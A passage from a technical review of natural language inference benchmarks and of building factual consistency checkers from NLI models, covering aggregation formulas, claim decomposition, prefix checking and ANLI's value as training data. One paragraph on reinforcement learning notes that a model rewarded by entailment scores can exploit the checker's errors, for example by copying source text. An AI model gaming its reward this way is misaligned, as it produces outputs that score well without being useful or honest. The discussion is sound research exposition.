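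| MT-DNN with added features | General language tasks, MIMIC-III notes | 83.3 | Wu and colleagues |

The two teams' results for the same model differ by about two points. Wu and colleagues also trained on MedNLI's development set, which may explain some of the difference. The sampling error with 1,422 test examples is also about two points, so many of the smaller gains in the table are uncertain.

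Training on general NLI data helped more than it had in 2018, when it added little or nothing to Romanov and Shivade's best models. BioBERT gained 3.6 points from training on SNLI and then MultiNLI. It gained only 1.3 points with the order reversed, and Nam and colleagues ran each model several times and kept the best result, so the 3.6-point gain is probably somewhat overstated.

Training MT-DNN on hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III also helped, raising Wu and colleagues' score by 1.5 points. Writing out medical abbreviations had no consistent effect in Nam and colleagues' experiments. It raised BioBERT's score by 0.9 points and lowered BERT's by 0.4.

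These models could still make surprising errors. In one test example, the premise lists symptoms that the patient denies having, and the hypothesis repeats it word for word, but BioBERT labelled the pair neutral. A consistency checker with this fault would reject a sentence copied exactly from the source.

### A medical reasoning model on MedNLI

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) prompted Fleming-R1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through medical questions, on 1,422 MedNLI pairs. Its accuracy was 79.0%, about four points below the best 2019 model in the table.

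The older models had an advantage because they had trained on more than 11,000 pairs written by the same four clinicians. They could learn the clinicians' writing habits and how sure the clinicians wanted to be before calling something definitely true. A model that answers from a prompt has to guess that threshold, so its lower score is weak evidence that it has less medical knowledge. *HealMed* also tests stronger models than Fleming-R1 on MedNLI.

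Lappin (2026) sees a similar pattern across NLI research in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. Language models do well on test sets that resemble their training data, but their performance declines quickly on other data. Lappin takes this as a sign that they rely on powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. That may be right, but some of the decline could come from differences between the datasets' labelling rules, such as those on outside knowledge.

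Khosravi and Huo mainly studied when a model should decline to answer. They had Fleming-R1 answer each question five times and measured confidence by the share of matching answers. Their method releases an answer only if confidence is above a cut-off, which it adjusts as results come in to keep errors among the released answers below a chosen limit.

With the error rate limited to 20%, the method released 28.9% of the MedNLI answers, and 6.7% of those were wrong, so agreement between repeated answers was a useful sign of which ones to trust. But the method was very cautious. An existing method, Learn then Test, released 66.6% of the answers with an error rate of 11.4%, also well below the limit, but it lacks a guarantee that holds continuously while the model is being updated. With a limit of 5%, Khosravi and Huo's method released no answers.

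The experiment relies on an automatic check of whether each answer was right, which on MedNLI means comparing the answer with the official label. A hospital verifying summaries would have no such labels and would need clinicians or another reliable check to supply them.

### Disagreement between people

An answer can differ from the official label without being a mistake. ChaosNLI, a dataset from 2020, has 100 new labels for each of more than 4,500 existing NLI examples. The examples come from SNLI, MultiNLI and abductive NLI, where the task is to choose the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events. Abductive NLI, often written αNLI, is unrelated to ANLI, which ChaosNLI doesn't cover.

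One MultiNLI example pairs the premise "Sorry but that's how it is." with the hypothesis that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. Of the 100 people, 48 chose entailment, 40 chose contradiction and 12 chose neutral. The answer depends on whether "sorry" is a real apology, and more careful annotators would not settle it. The official label is contradiction, so Llama 3.1 405B was scored as correct for choosing it, although 60 of the 100 people chose a different label.

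In ChaosNLI, the most common of an example's 100 labels differs from the official one for 32% of the MultiNLI examples, 25% of the SNLI examples and 11% of the abductive NLI examples. The SNLI and MultiNLI examples are harder than average for those datasets, so the share of doubtful labels in the full datasets is probably lower. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on the MultiNLI examples rose from 64.0% to 69.7% when Madaan and colleagues scored it against the most common labels instead of the official ones. They also read 40 of its errors on MultiNLI and found some room for interpretation in every one.

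A single correct label hides how divided people are. Entropy is one way to measure this. If *p* is the share of people who chose each label, then:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1.58 if the three labels are equally popular. It is 1.40 for the "sorry" example. Llama 3.1 405B was nearly always right when entropy was low, and its accuracy fell as entropy rose.

Madaan and colleagues also compared the probabilities a model gave to the labels with the shares of people who chose them. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no label in common:

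JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

If a model gives entailment a probability of 1 in the "sorry" example, its top label matches the most popular human choice. But its divergence from the distribution of the 100 people's labels is about 0.33, because it gives no probability to the other labels some of them chose. Larger models came closer to the human distributions than smaller ones, but all six were much further from them than two separate groups of people were from each other. Such overconfidence would also matter in a consistency checker that uses entailment scores to decide which statements need a closer look.

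ChaosNLI has no labels for ANLI, but the agreement between ANLI's verifiers gives a rough idea of how high a score could reasonably go. The first two verifiers split on about 32% of the A3 examples that Nie and colleagues kept, and in each split one of the two disagreed with the official label. About 16% of their votes were wrong by that label, so a typical verifier scored about 84%. Someone new would probably score a little lower, because Nie and colleagues had discarded the examples on which most verifiers disagreed with the writer.

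Disagreement between people can't fully explain why the base models that Madaan and colleagues tested stayed below 70% on A3. On MedNLI, by contrast, the best single model of 2019 scored 83.3%, close to the 85% agreement between the two radiologists. A higher score there may therefore mean only that a model has become better at predicting how four particular clinicians distinguished entailment from neutral.

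## Turning an inference model into a factual consistency score

An NLI model labels one pair of fairly short texts, but a consistency checker has to compare a whole summary or answer with a source that may be several pages long. Anyone building a checker has to decide which pieces of text to compare, how to combine the scores, and how high the combined score must be for the summary or answer to pass.

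### From three probabilities to one decision

For each pair, an NLI model computes a raw number for each label: *s*ₑ for entailment, *s*ₙ for neutral and *s*𝒸 for contradiction. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. For entailment:

pₑ = exp(sₑ) / (exp(sₑ) + exp(sₙ) + exp(s𝒸))

Most checkers use pₑ as the entailment score. Some subtract the probability of contradiction and use pₑ − p𝒸, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose two statements both have a pₑ of 0.10, but the first has probabilities of 0.85 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, and the second has 0.05 for neutral and 0.85 for contradiction. Then pₑ − p𝒸 is 0.05 for the first and −0.75 for the second. A checker should reject both, so distinguishing them adds little.

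*Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two formulas on six sets of news summaries. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of consistent texts that a checker accepts and the share of inconsistent texts that it rejects. Guessing scores 50. With single sentences as premises, pₑ scored 75.1 and pₑ − p𝒸 scored 69.0. With the whole article as the premise, the gap was only 0.6 points.

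The checker then accepts a text if its score is above a threshold *t*. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, warn that these scores are not calibrated, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of such statements are supported, and 0.5, the natural choice for *t*, may not be the best one.

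With labelled examples, researchers can choose the threshold that works best. In *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues picked the threshold that maximized the geometric mean of the share of inconsistent texts caught and the share of consistent texts accepted. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) kept 0.5 for every dataset because they wanted a checker that could be used on new material without tuning. They found that most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

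Thresholds must be tuned on examples that are not in the test set. Glover and colleagues could not reproduce one published result for SummaC, a widely used checker, and learned from its developers that they had tuned the thresholds on the test set.

### The whole source against the whole output

The simplest design makes the whole source *D* the premise and the whole output *S* the hypothesis:

score = pₑ(D, S)

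This takes one run of the model, but the texts are much longer than those in NLI training data. Schuster and colleagues found that premises average 17 tokens in SNLI, 28 in MultiNLI and 80 in ANLI, while the articles in the six sets of news summaries average 679. Many NLI models also accept only about 512 tokens, so the end of a long source is cut off and any statement based on that part looks unsupported.

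An NLI model can also miss an error when the texts are long. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the article does not support the last of three summary sentences. An NLI model that read both texts whole gave entailment a probability of 0.91. When the same model compared the texts sentence by sentence, its highest entailment score for the unsupported sentence was 0.04.

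Some inference models judge whole texts much less accurately than others. Laban and colleagues tested one model trained on MultiNLI and another trained on both MultiNLI and VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset based on edits to Wikipedia. Comparing pairs of sentences instead of whole texts raised the first model's balanced accuracy from 56.4 to 70.3, but the second model scored 72.1 with both methods.

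### SummaC's grid of sentence pairs

SummaC splits the source into sentences D₁ to D_M and the output into sentences S₁ to S_N, and runs the NLI model on every pair. For each output sentence, it keeps the score of the source sentence that supports it best. It then averages these scores:

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ pₑ(Dᵢ, Sⱼ)

Suppose a summary has two sentences and its source has three:

| | First summary sentence | Second summary sentence |
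|---|---|---|
| First source sentence | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Second source sentence | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Third source sentence | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Best match | **0.92** | **0.30** |

The mean of the best matches is (0.92 + 0.30)/2 = 0.61, so the summary passes at a threshold of 0.5. Schuster and colleagues also tried taking the minimum:

score = minⱼ maxᵢ pₑ(Dᵢ, Sⱼ)

This gives 0.30, and the summary fails. The minimum fits the strict definition of consistency, under which one unsupported statement makes a text inconsistent. The mean lets well-supported sentences make up for an unsupported one, especially in longer summaries. If one sentence scores 0.05 and the rest score 0.95, the mean is 0.65 for three sentences and 0.86 for ten. In Laban and colleagues' example, the best matches are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their mean of 0.67 would pass a threshold of 0.5.

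The minimum has the opposite weakness, because one mistake by the NLI model can give a consistent text a low score. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one sentence in about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of consistent ten-sentence texts.

A compromise is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down more than they do the ordinary mean:

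score = N / Σⱼ (1/mⱼ), where mⱼ is the best match for sentence j

In the example, the harmonic mean is 2/(1/0.92 + 1/0.30) = 0.45, so the summary narrowly fails. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) used the harmonic mean instead of the minimum because the minimum is sensitive to the checker's errors.

In practice, the choice between the mean and the minimum can matter less than these examples suggest. One version of Schuster and colleagues' checker averaged 73.3 on the six datasets with the mean and 73.5 with the minimum. They had tuned a threshold for each dataset, and a higher threshold can make the mean reject some of the summaries that the minimum would reject. At 0.65, the mean would also reject the summary in the table.

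Taking the best match also means that every extra source sentence is another chance for a falsely high score. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version of SummaC that uses all the scores for an output sentence. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges and combines the counts using weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples. This version averaged 74.4, against 72.1 for the simple one, but its low scores are harder to trace to particular source sentences.

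### Support spread over two sentences

The grid compares an output sentence with only one source sentence at a time. Suppose a source contains these two sentences:

- "Lopez joined the hospital in 2015."
- "Three years later, Lopez took over the surgery department."

The summary reads "Lopez took over surgery in 2018." A reader can work out the year from the two source sentences together, but not from either one alone. If the NLI model pairs each source sentence with the summary and scores the pairs 0.04 and 0.21, the best match is 0.21 and the checker rejects a consistent summary. Using the mean or the minimum instead would not help, because neither pair contains all the evidence.

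The remedy is a longer premise. Laban and colleagues tried blocks of two neighbouring source sentences, which raised the second version of SummaC by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Glover and colleagues instead picked the source sentences with the highest entailment scores, joined them into one premise and ran the model again. They also tried the whole article as the premise, up to 500 tokens, for each summary sentence:

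score = (1/N) Σⱼ pₑ(D, Sⱼ)

The table shows their results on the six sets of news summaries, all with the same NLI model and with pₑ as the score.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | Whole summary | 72.3 |
| One sentence | One sentence | 75.1 |
| Best-scoring sentences, joined | One sentence | 76.1 |
| Whole article | One sentence | 76.4 |
| One sentence | Part of a sentence | 71.4 |
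| Best-scoring sentences, joined | Part of a sentence | 73.3 |

Splitting the summary into sentences helped, but splitting the article did not, at least for this model. Glover and colleagues warn that some other NLI models do much worse with long premises. The ranking also changed with the measure. When they compared the scores with people's ratings on one of the six datasets, the whole-article premise did worse than the joined sentences.

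Joining the best-scoring sentences would not always fix the Lopez summary's score. The method picks sentences by how well each supports the statement on its own, so in a long article it might leave out the sentence about 2015.

### Claim decomposition

A sentence can contain several facts, and one of them may be wrong. In claim decomposition, a language model first splits the output into short claims c₁ to c_K, each stating a single fact. The checker then scores each claim. Tang and colleagues accept a sentence only if every claim in it passes, which amounts to taking the minimum:

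score = minₖ pₑ(D, cₖ)

If there are several source documents, they use the one that supports the claim best. This has the same weakness as the grid, on a larger scale, because the evidence may be spread across several documents.

In one example, a summary sentence states that some airlines consider both weather and labor problems to be out of their hands, and that experts disagree. The sentence splits into four claims: airlines say this about weather, airlines say this about labor, experts disagree about weather, and experts disagree about labor. In the source interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather but not the one about labor. Only the third claim is unsupported, so splitting the sentence shows where the error is.

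Decomposition can also help the grid with sentences that merge facts from different parts of the source. "Lopez joined the hospital in 2015 and later ran surgery" splits into two claims, each with its own source sentence. Decomposition can't help with "Lopez took over surgery in 2018", because the date of the appointment is a single fact that depends on two source sentences.

The splitting can introduce errors of its own. Hu and colleagues read cases in which a checker was right about the original text but wrong after decomposition, and found four kinds:

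- **Omission:** a claim or a logical link, such as cause or contrast, disappears.
- **Ambiguity:** a claim contains "he" or "this event" with nothing to show who or what it means.
- **Over-decomposition:** the splitter repeats facts or breaks simple ones into fragments.
- **Altered meaning:** a claim adds to the original or contradicts it.

They give the example of a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter, whose success is said to depend on several factors. One splitter produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which no longer names the aircraft or what the factor affects. Another left out the sentence about success.

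### Whether decomposition helps

In an early test by Glover and colleagues, splitting summary sentences into smaller units lowered balanced accuracy by about three points. They split the sentences using rules based on a grammatical analysis, so a modern language model might have produced better units.

Tang and colleagues used a language model to decompose sentences into claims, and tested eight checkers on ten datasets, nine of which could be decomposed further. Four specialised checkers gained between 0.1 and 1.2 points, three lost between 1.4 and 3.3, and GPT-4 gained 0.3. Because a sentence typically yields two to four claims, decomposition also made checking two to four times as expensive. Tang and colleagues advise against it unless it clearly improves accuracy.

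Hu and colleagues looked for a pattern in these mixed results. They tested three splitters, named after the projects they come from, on single sentences from Wikipedia and on longer answers from ChatGPT. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Checker | Text | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Wikipedia sentences | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MiniCheck | Wikipedia sentences | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
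| MiniCheck | ChatGPT answers | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT answers | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

They conclude that decomposition tends to help weak checkers and long texts, and to hurt strong checkers and short texts. Their explanation is a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, with k_o for the original text and k_d for the simpler claims. Let e be the chance of an error in finding evidence for the original, and E the combined chance of errors in splitting the text and finding evidence for all the claims. Decomposition helps if:

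A(k_d) × (1 − E) > A(k_o) × (1 − e)

Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% on the original to 80% on the claims improves overall, from 57% to 68%. A strong checker whose accuracy rises only from 85% to 90% gets worse overall, from about 81% to 77%.

A further experiment by Hu and colleagues fits the explanation, although they did not measure the two error rates. They made texts of one to nine sentences from chatbot answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, the checker's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine.

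All these experiments searched for evidence separately for each claim. A summary checker already has the source, so it avoids search errors, and decomposition might work somewhat better there. Better splitting also helps. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the four kinds of error and revise the claims, the FActScore splitter's result on ChatGPT answers with GPT-4o-mini rose from 57.9 to 67.0.

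Later work mostly supports the idea that decomposition helps only under certain conditions. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) finds that a checker's confidence closely tracks its accuracy across different sizes of claim, so developers could use confidence to choose a size without labelled data. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) uses real-world claims with evidence that people selected for each part. Decomposition helped when the checker received this matching evidence and judged the parts reliably. With less specific evidence or unreliable judgments, it could make no difference or do harm.

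*CREDENCE* (2026) reports the largest gain. Decomposition raised accuracy on all five fact-checking datasets, including by 0.2 points on FEVER, whose claims are already simple, and by 25.8 points on SciFact, whose scientific claims often combine two or three facts. However, the paper describes two different rules for combining the labels. One takes a majority vote, and the other refutes the whole claim if any part is refuted. The choice matters for judging factual consistency because a majority vote would accept a text with two true claims and one false one.

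In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) split premises and hypotheses into single-fact statements, then turned each statement into triples such as "child – AtLocation – outdoors", using only 28 relations. They added related triples from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. A small language model then chose the label from the triples, without access to the original text.

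On SNLI, this model scored 89.7%, 1.9 points below the same model trained on the text. On ANLI, it scored 13.9 points lower on A1, 11.0 on A2 and 9.0 on A3. The cause was probably lost information, since training on about 600,000 more pairs hardly narrowed the gap. For example, "in 1953" and "since 1953" became identical, and comparisons such as "taller than" had no relation of their own. ANLI's writers often built their hypotheses around such details.

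Decomposition alone did not cause these losses. Boufouss and colleagues did not test a model that reads the single-fact statements as ordinary sentences, so most of the loss could have come from the triples. Some of it began earlier, because the program that split the text got stuck repeating itself on 7% of ANLI's sentences, and the clean-up may have removed real facts. The ANLI figures also come from single training runs.

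### Checking text while it is being written

All these designs need a complete sentence. A language model writes one token at a time, so a checker that could score unfinished text could steer the model away from an error. Earlier methods had the model quickly finish the summary for each possible next token, then scored the result. This is slow, and the checker may penalise a good beginning because of a mistake in the quickly generated ending.

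*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) scores the unfinished text directly. It counts a beginning, or prefix, as entailed if the source would entail some sensible completion of it. Given the sentence about the ferry that left Bergen with forty passengers, "The ferry carried forty" is entailed because "passengers" could follow. "The ferry carried forty cars" is not entailed, because normally no continuation could make it consistent with the source.

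The checker is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained first on complete texts, including ANLI, and then on prefixes. The prefixes come from summaries in which the first unsupported phrase was marked. A prefix that ends before the phrase is labeled as entailed, and one that includes the whole phrase is labeled as not entailed. Prefixes that stop partway through the phrase were left out because their label would be unclear.

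While a summary is being written, the checker computes p = pₑ(D, prefix + next token) for each likely next token. If p is below 0.5, it lowers the token's logit, the raw score from which the writing model calculates the token's probability:

new logit = old logit + λ × log(p / (1 − p))

The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ = 1 and p = 0.2, the penalty is log(0.25), which divides the token's probability by four relative to unpenalized tokens. Tokens with p above 0.5 get no penalty, so the checker discourages unsupported words without rewarding any particular wording.

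Harary and colleagues tested this on 2,500 articles from each of two news datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. They measured the percentage of summary sentences that a larger version of MiniCheck classified as supported.

| Writing model | XSum, normal | XSum, with prefix checks | CNN/DailyMail, normal | CNN/DailyMail, with prefix checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 66.7 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
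| Llama, 3 billion | 76.2 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 81.5 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 90.8 |

With prefix checks, the 3-billion-parameter model matched the 8-billion-parameter model without them on XSum but scored lower on CNN/DailyMail (85.8 against 87.9), although the paper's abstract describes the two as matching. The checks made the smallest model up to 2.9 times slower and the largest about 1.4 times slower. The older method, which checks summaries only after they are finished, took more than 20 times as long as the prefix checks and improved the smallest model less. GPT-4.1 also rated the summaries as more faithful with the prefix checks, but no people judged them.

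The checker is weakest at the start of a sentence. In roughly the first third, its F1 score for detecting unsupported prefixes was 27.0, compared with 4.9 for the version without prefix training. Harary and colleagues read 60 of its errors and attributed few to missing context. Most were ordinary NLI mistakes, such as failing to draw an inference or relying on shared words. The method also requires access to the generating model's logits, which many commercial services don't provide.

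### Four uses of the score

**Evaluating systems.** Researchers compare systems by averaging the scores of their outputs. An imperfect checker can still rank systems correctly. Suppose it accepts 90% of consistent texts and 20% of inconsistent ones. A system that is consistent 80% of the time will score 76%, and one that is consistent 60% of the time will score 62%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, but the order stays the same. The order can change if the checker's error rates differ between systems, for example because one system often merges facts from several sentences and the grid wrongly rejects the merged sentences.

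A system can write several candidate texts and keep the one with the highest consistency score. This requires the score to rank texts about the same source correctly, but it doesn't require a threshold. Adding candidates makes it more likely that the model will wrongly give one of them a high score. Laban and colleagues note that in a 2019 experiment, using the NLI models of the time to choose summaries could increase the number of errors.

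Developers can use a checker to filter inconsistent examples out of training data. With the same error rates, it would keep 720 of 800 consistent examples and 40 of 200 inconsistent ones, reducing the inconsistent share from 20% to about 5%. The 80 consistent examples it discards may not be a random selection. If the checker is biased against negative statements, the filtered training data will contain too few of them.

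Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and researchers have used entailment scores as the reward for news summaries and radiology reports. The model can then learn to exploit any systematic error in the entailment scores. For instance, copying a sentence from the source should earn a high score even if the summary is unhelpful. One remedy is to combine the entailment score with a measure of content. Laban and colleagues describe a 2018 system that did this by adding an entailment component to a reward based on ROUGE.

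Training also requires a very large number of scores, so speed matters. In Laban and colleagues' test, the simple version of SummaC processed 435 documents a minute, compared with 23 to 34 for checkers that generate and answer questions about the text. Harary and colleagues explain that an earlier reward system gave its entailment reward only at the end of the summary because ordinary NLI models expect complete sentences. They suggest that prefix scores could instead show the model which word introduced an error, but they did not test this.

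## Whether training on ANLI improves consistency checking

Training on ANLI's examples might produce better consistency checkers, and scores on its test sets might predict which models will check consistency well. These two claims need separate evidence, because ANLI could be good training data even if its test scores don't predict checking performance.

### Ranking a correct sentence above an incorrect one

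*Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), published shortly before ANLI, tested whether NLI models could pick out accurate summaries. Crowd workers judged five machine-written summaries of each of 200 news articles. From these, the researchers assembled 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence about the same content. A model gets an item right if it gives the correct sentence the higher entailment score.

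One source sentence reports that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary states that the house "was built for inspection". All five NLI models gave the incorrect summary an entailment probability of at least 96%, and only BERT gave the correct summary a higher score.

The best model, ESIM, chose the correct sentence in 67.6% of items. BERT scored 64.1%, although it was by far the strongest of the five models on NLI benchmarks. Crowd workers scored 83.9%.

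Falke and colleagues also used the models to choose between whole summaries. On 107 articles that each had both correct and incorrect summaries among five candidates, the summarizer's own first choice was wrong 42.1% of the time and BERT's choice was wrong 28.0% of the time. But on 100 new articles with 100 candidates each, using ESIM to choose raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%. BERT was not available for that test. The researchers concluded that performance on NLI "does not directly transfer" to the task.

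Those five models had been trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes and Herudek (2020) repeated the 373-item test with the smaller "base" versions of three models, which they trained on MultiNLI and then on ANLI.

| Model | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI, then ANLI | Additional items correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.31% | 75.33% | 15 |
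| RoBERTa | 78.55% | 82.57% | 15 |
| XLNet | 79.35% | 80.96% | 6 |

All three models improved, but not by many items. Whether a net gain of 15 could be due to chance depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if training on ANLI corrected 20 answers and spoiled 5, but quite a plausible one if it corrected 50 and spoiled 35. Barrantes and Herudek report only the totals, not how many answers changed each way.

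Other details of the training made at least as much difference as adding ANLI. Barrantes and Herudek's BERT model got 27 more items right than Falke and colleagues' BERT before any training on ANLI, although both had been trained on MultiNLI. They presume that the implementations differed. They did not test whether the same amount of extra training on ordinary NLI data would have helped as much as ANLI.

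Every input was cut to 128 tokens to save computing time. ANLI's premises average about 80 tokens, but some of the longer ones lost their endings, which may have contained the evidence for the label. This may have made ANLI look less useful than it is.

The test also left little room for improvement. After training on ANLI, RoBERTa got 308 items right, only five fewer than the crowd workers. Some items hardly measure consistency. In one, the correct summary states that Nicolas Sarkozy's alliance "has won the departmental elections", and the supposedly incorrect one differs only in leaving out "the".

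### The results of *TRUE*

*TRUE* tested an ANLI-trained checker on far more material in 2022. Honovich and colleagues trained T5-11B, Google's 11-billion-parameter language model, on ANLI and gave it the whole source as the premise and the whole output as the hypothesis. They compared it with SummaC and with Q², a question-answering method that generates questions about phrases in the output, answers them from the source, and uses an NLI model to compare the answers.

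The table gives ROC AUC on all 11 datasets. "Combined" is the average of the three checkers' scores for each text.

| Dataset | Kind of text | T5-11B with ANLI | SummaC | Q² | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | News summaries | 89.4 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 91.2 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 80.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| MNBM | News summaries | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| QAGS-CNN/DM | News summaries | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 87.7 |
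| QAGS-XSum | News summaries | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 86.2 |
| Q² dataset | Dialogue | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| DialFact | Dialogue | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 90.4 |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 91.2 |
| FEVER | Fact-checking claims | 93.2 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 94.7 |
| VitaminC | Fact-checking claims | 88.3 | 97.9 | 81.4 | 96.1 |
| Average without FEVER and VitaminC | | 81.5 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

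The averages leave out the two fact-checking datasets because SummaC's NLI model had been trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER. The next best method averaged 72.2, and a simple count of shared words averaged 63.8.

The three leading checkers were almost tied on average but did well on different texts. The ANLI model was ahead on MNBM and QAGS-XSum, which consist of very short summaries of BBC articles, while Q² was ahead on two of the three dialogue sets. These differences explain why combining all three checkers gained 4.5 points. When the combination corrected a mistake, usually only one of the three had made it.

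Training on ANLI does not fully explain T5-11B's score. Honovich and colleagues also trained T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, on ANLI, and it averaged 76.8, 4.7 points less than T5-11B. SummaC matched T5-11B with an NLI model of only 60 million parameters, trained on other data and applied sentence by sentence. *TRUE* did not include a T5-11B trained on MultiNLI, which would have shown how much ANLI itself contributed.

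All three checkers did moderately worse on sources longer than 200 tokens, including SummaC, which was designed for long documents. On sources of more than 500 tokens, the ANLI model and Q² still scored above 82.5, which surprised the researchers because both process the whole source at once.

Some of the checkers' apparent errors were mistakes in the datasets. Honovich and colleagues reread 80 examples that all three checkers had got wrong and found that 35 had the wrong label. Of 100 examples that one or two checkers had got wrong, 27 were mislabelled, compared with 10 of 100 chosen at random.

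Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect checker could reach. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong among both the consistent and the inconsistent texts. In 81% of the pairs that ROC AUC compares, both labels are right, and the perfect checker ranks them as the labels require. In 18%, one label is wrong, so the two texts are really of the same kind and the checker agrees with the labels half the time. In the last 1%, both labels are wrong and it always disagrees. Its ROC AUC is therefore:

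0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90

Error rates must vary between datasets, since the combined checkers reached 96.1 on VitaminC. But part of the gap between 86 and 100 probably comes from errors in the labels rather than in the checkers' judgments.

The checkers also made real mistakes, often over small details. One source says that "philately" is the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin. The generated text calls "philately" itself a French word, and all three checkers accepted it.

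### ANLI against other NLI data

To measure what ANLI contributes, researchers have to train the same model on different datasets. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) did this with three sizes of T5 in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*. They compared ANLI with MultiNLI, WANLI (about 100,000 examples that people and a language model produced together) and their own synthetic dataset, GNLI.

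To make GNLI, one language model wrote premises in 38 kinds of text, such as product reviews, legal documents and phone conversations. A second model, adapted to the task with MultiNLI, wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise. This produced about 685,000 examples. In a sample of 490 on which at least two of three human annotators agreed, the model's label matched the annotators' label 80% of the time.

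The table shows average ROC AUC over all 11 datasets in *TRUE*.

| Training data | T5-Small (60 million parameters) | T5-Large (770 million) | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| GNLI | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Training T5-Large on ANLI gave clearly better results than training it on MultiNLI, even though ANLI has less than half as many examples. For T5-11B, the model through which ANLI became known in this field, the advantage was only 0.2 points. The ANLI-trained T5-11B did better than the MultiNLI-trained one on the five sets of news summaries, averaging 81.4 against 80.2, but worse on the three dialogue sets, averaging 78.5 against 82.3. MultiNLI includes telephone conversations, which may have helped with the dialogue sets.

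T5-Small learned almost nothing useful from ANLI, and its score of 51.8 is close to guessing. It scored only 48.3% on ANLI itself, about the same as RoBERTa scored without the premises. T5-Small may therefore have learned ANLI's annotation artifacts instead of inference.

ANLI seems most useful as part of a mixture. T5-11B scored 85.7 when trained on MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI together, two points higher than with the best of the three alone and almost the same as with GNLI.

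### Training on machine-written summaries

Few examples in NLI datasets resemble a full article paired with a real summary. Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, produced such examples automatically. They trained T5 models of five sizes to write summaries and ran them all on the same news articles. Small models make more and different mistakes than large ones, so the summaries contained a wide range of natural errors. FLAN-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent, producing 1.4 million examples. Experts checked 100 of them and agreed with 89 of the labels.

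Adding this data to ANLI raised T5-11B's average on the five summarization datasets in *TRUE* from 82.7 to 87.8. This beat the 84.9 scored by FLAN-PaLM, a model about 50 times larger. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that T5-11B benefited from specializing in one task and from training on the same kind of text as the test.

They also ran a smaller experiment that separates the two sources of data, using only 100,000 synthetic examples:

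| Training data | T5-Base | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 74.8 | 82.0 |
| TrueTeacher | 79.4 | 85.2 |
| TrueTeacher and ANLI | 81.9 | 86.4 |

Training on TrueTeacher's data worked better than training on ANLI for both T5-Base and T5-11B, but adding ANLI to TrueTeacher's data still raised scores by 1.2 to 2.5 points. T5-Base trained on both datasets did as well as the much larger T5-11B trained on ANLI alone.

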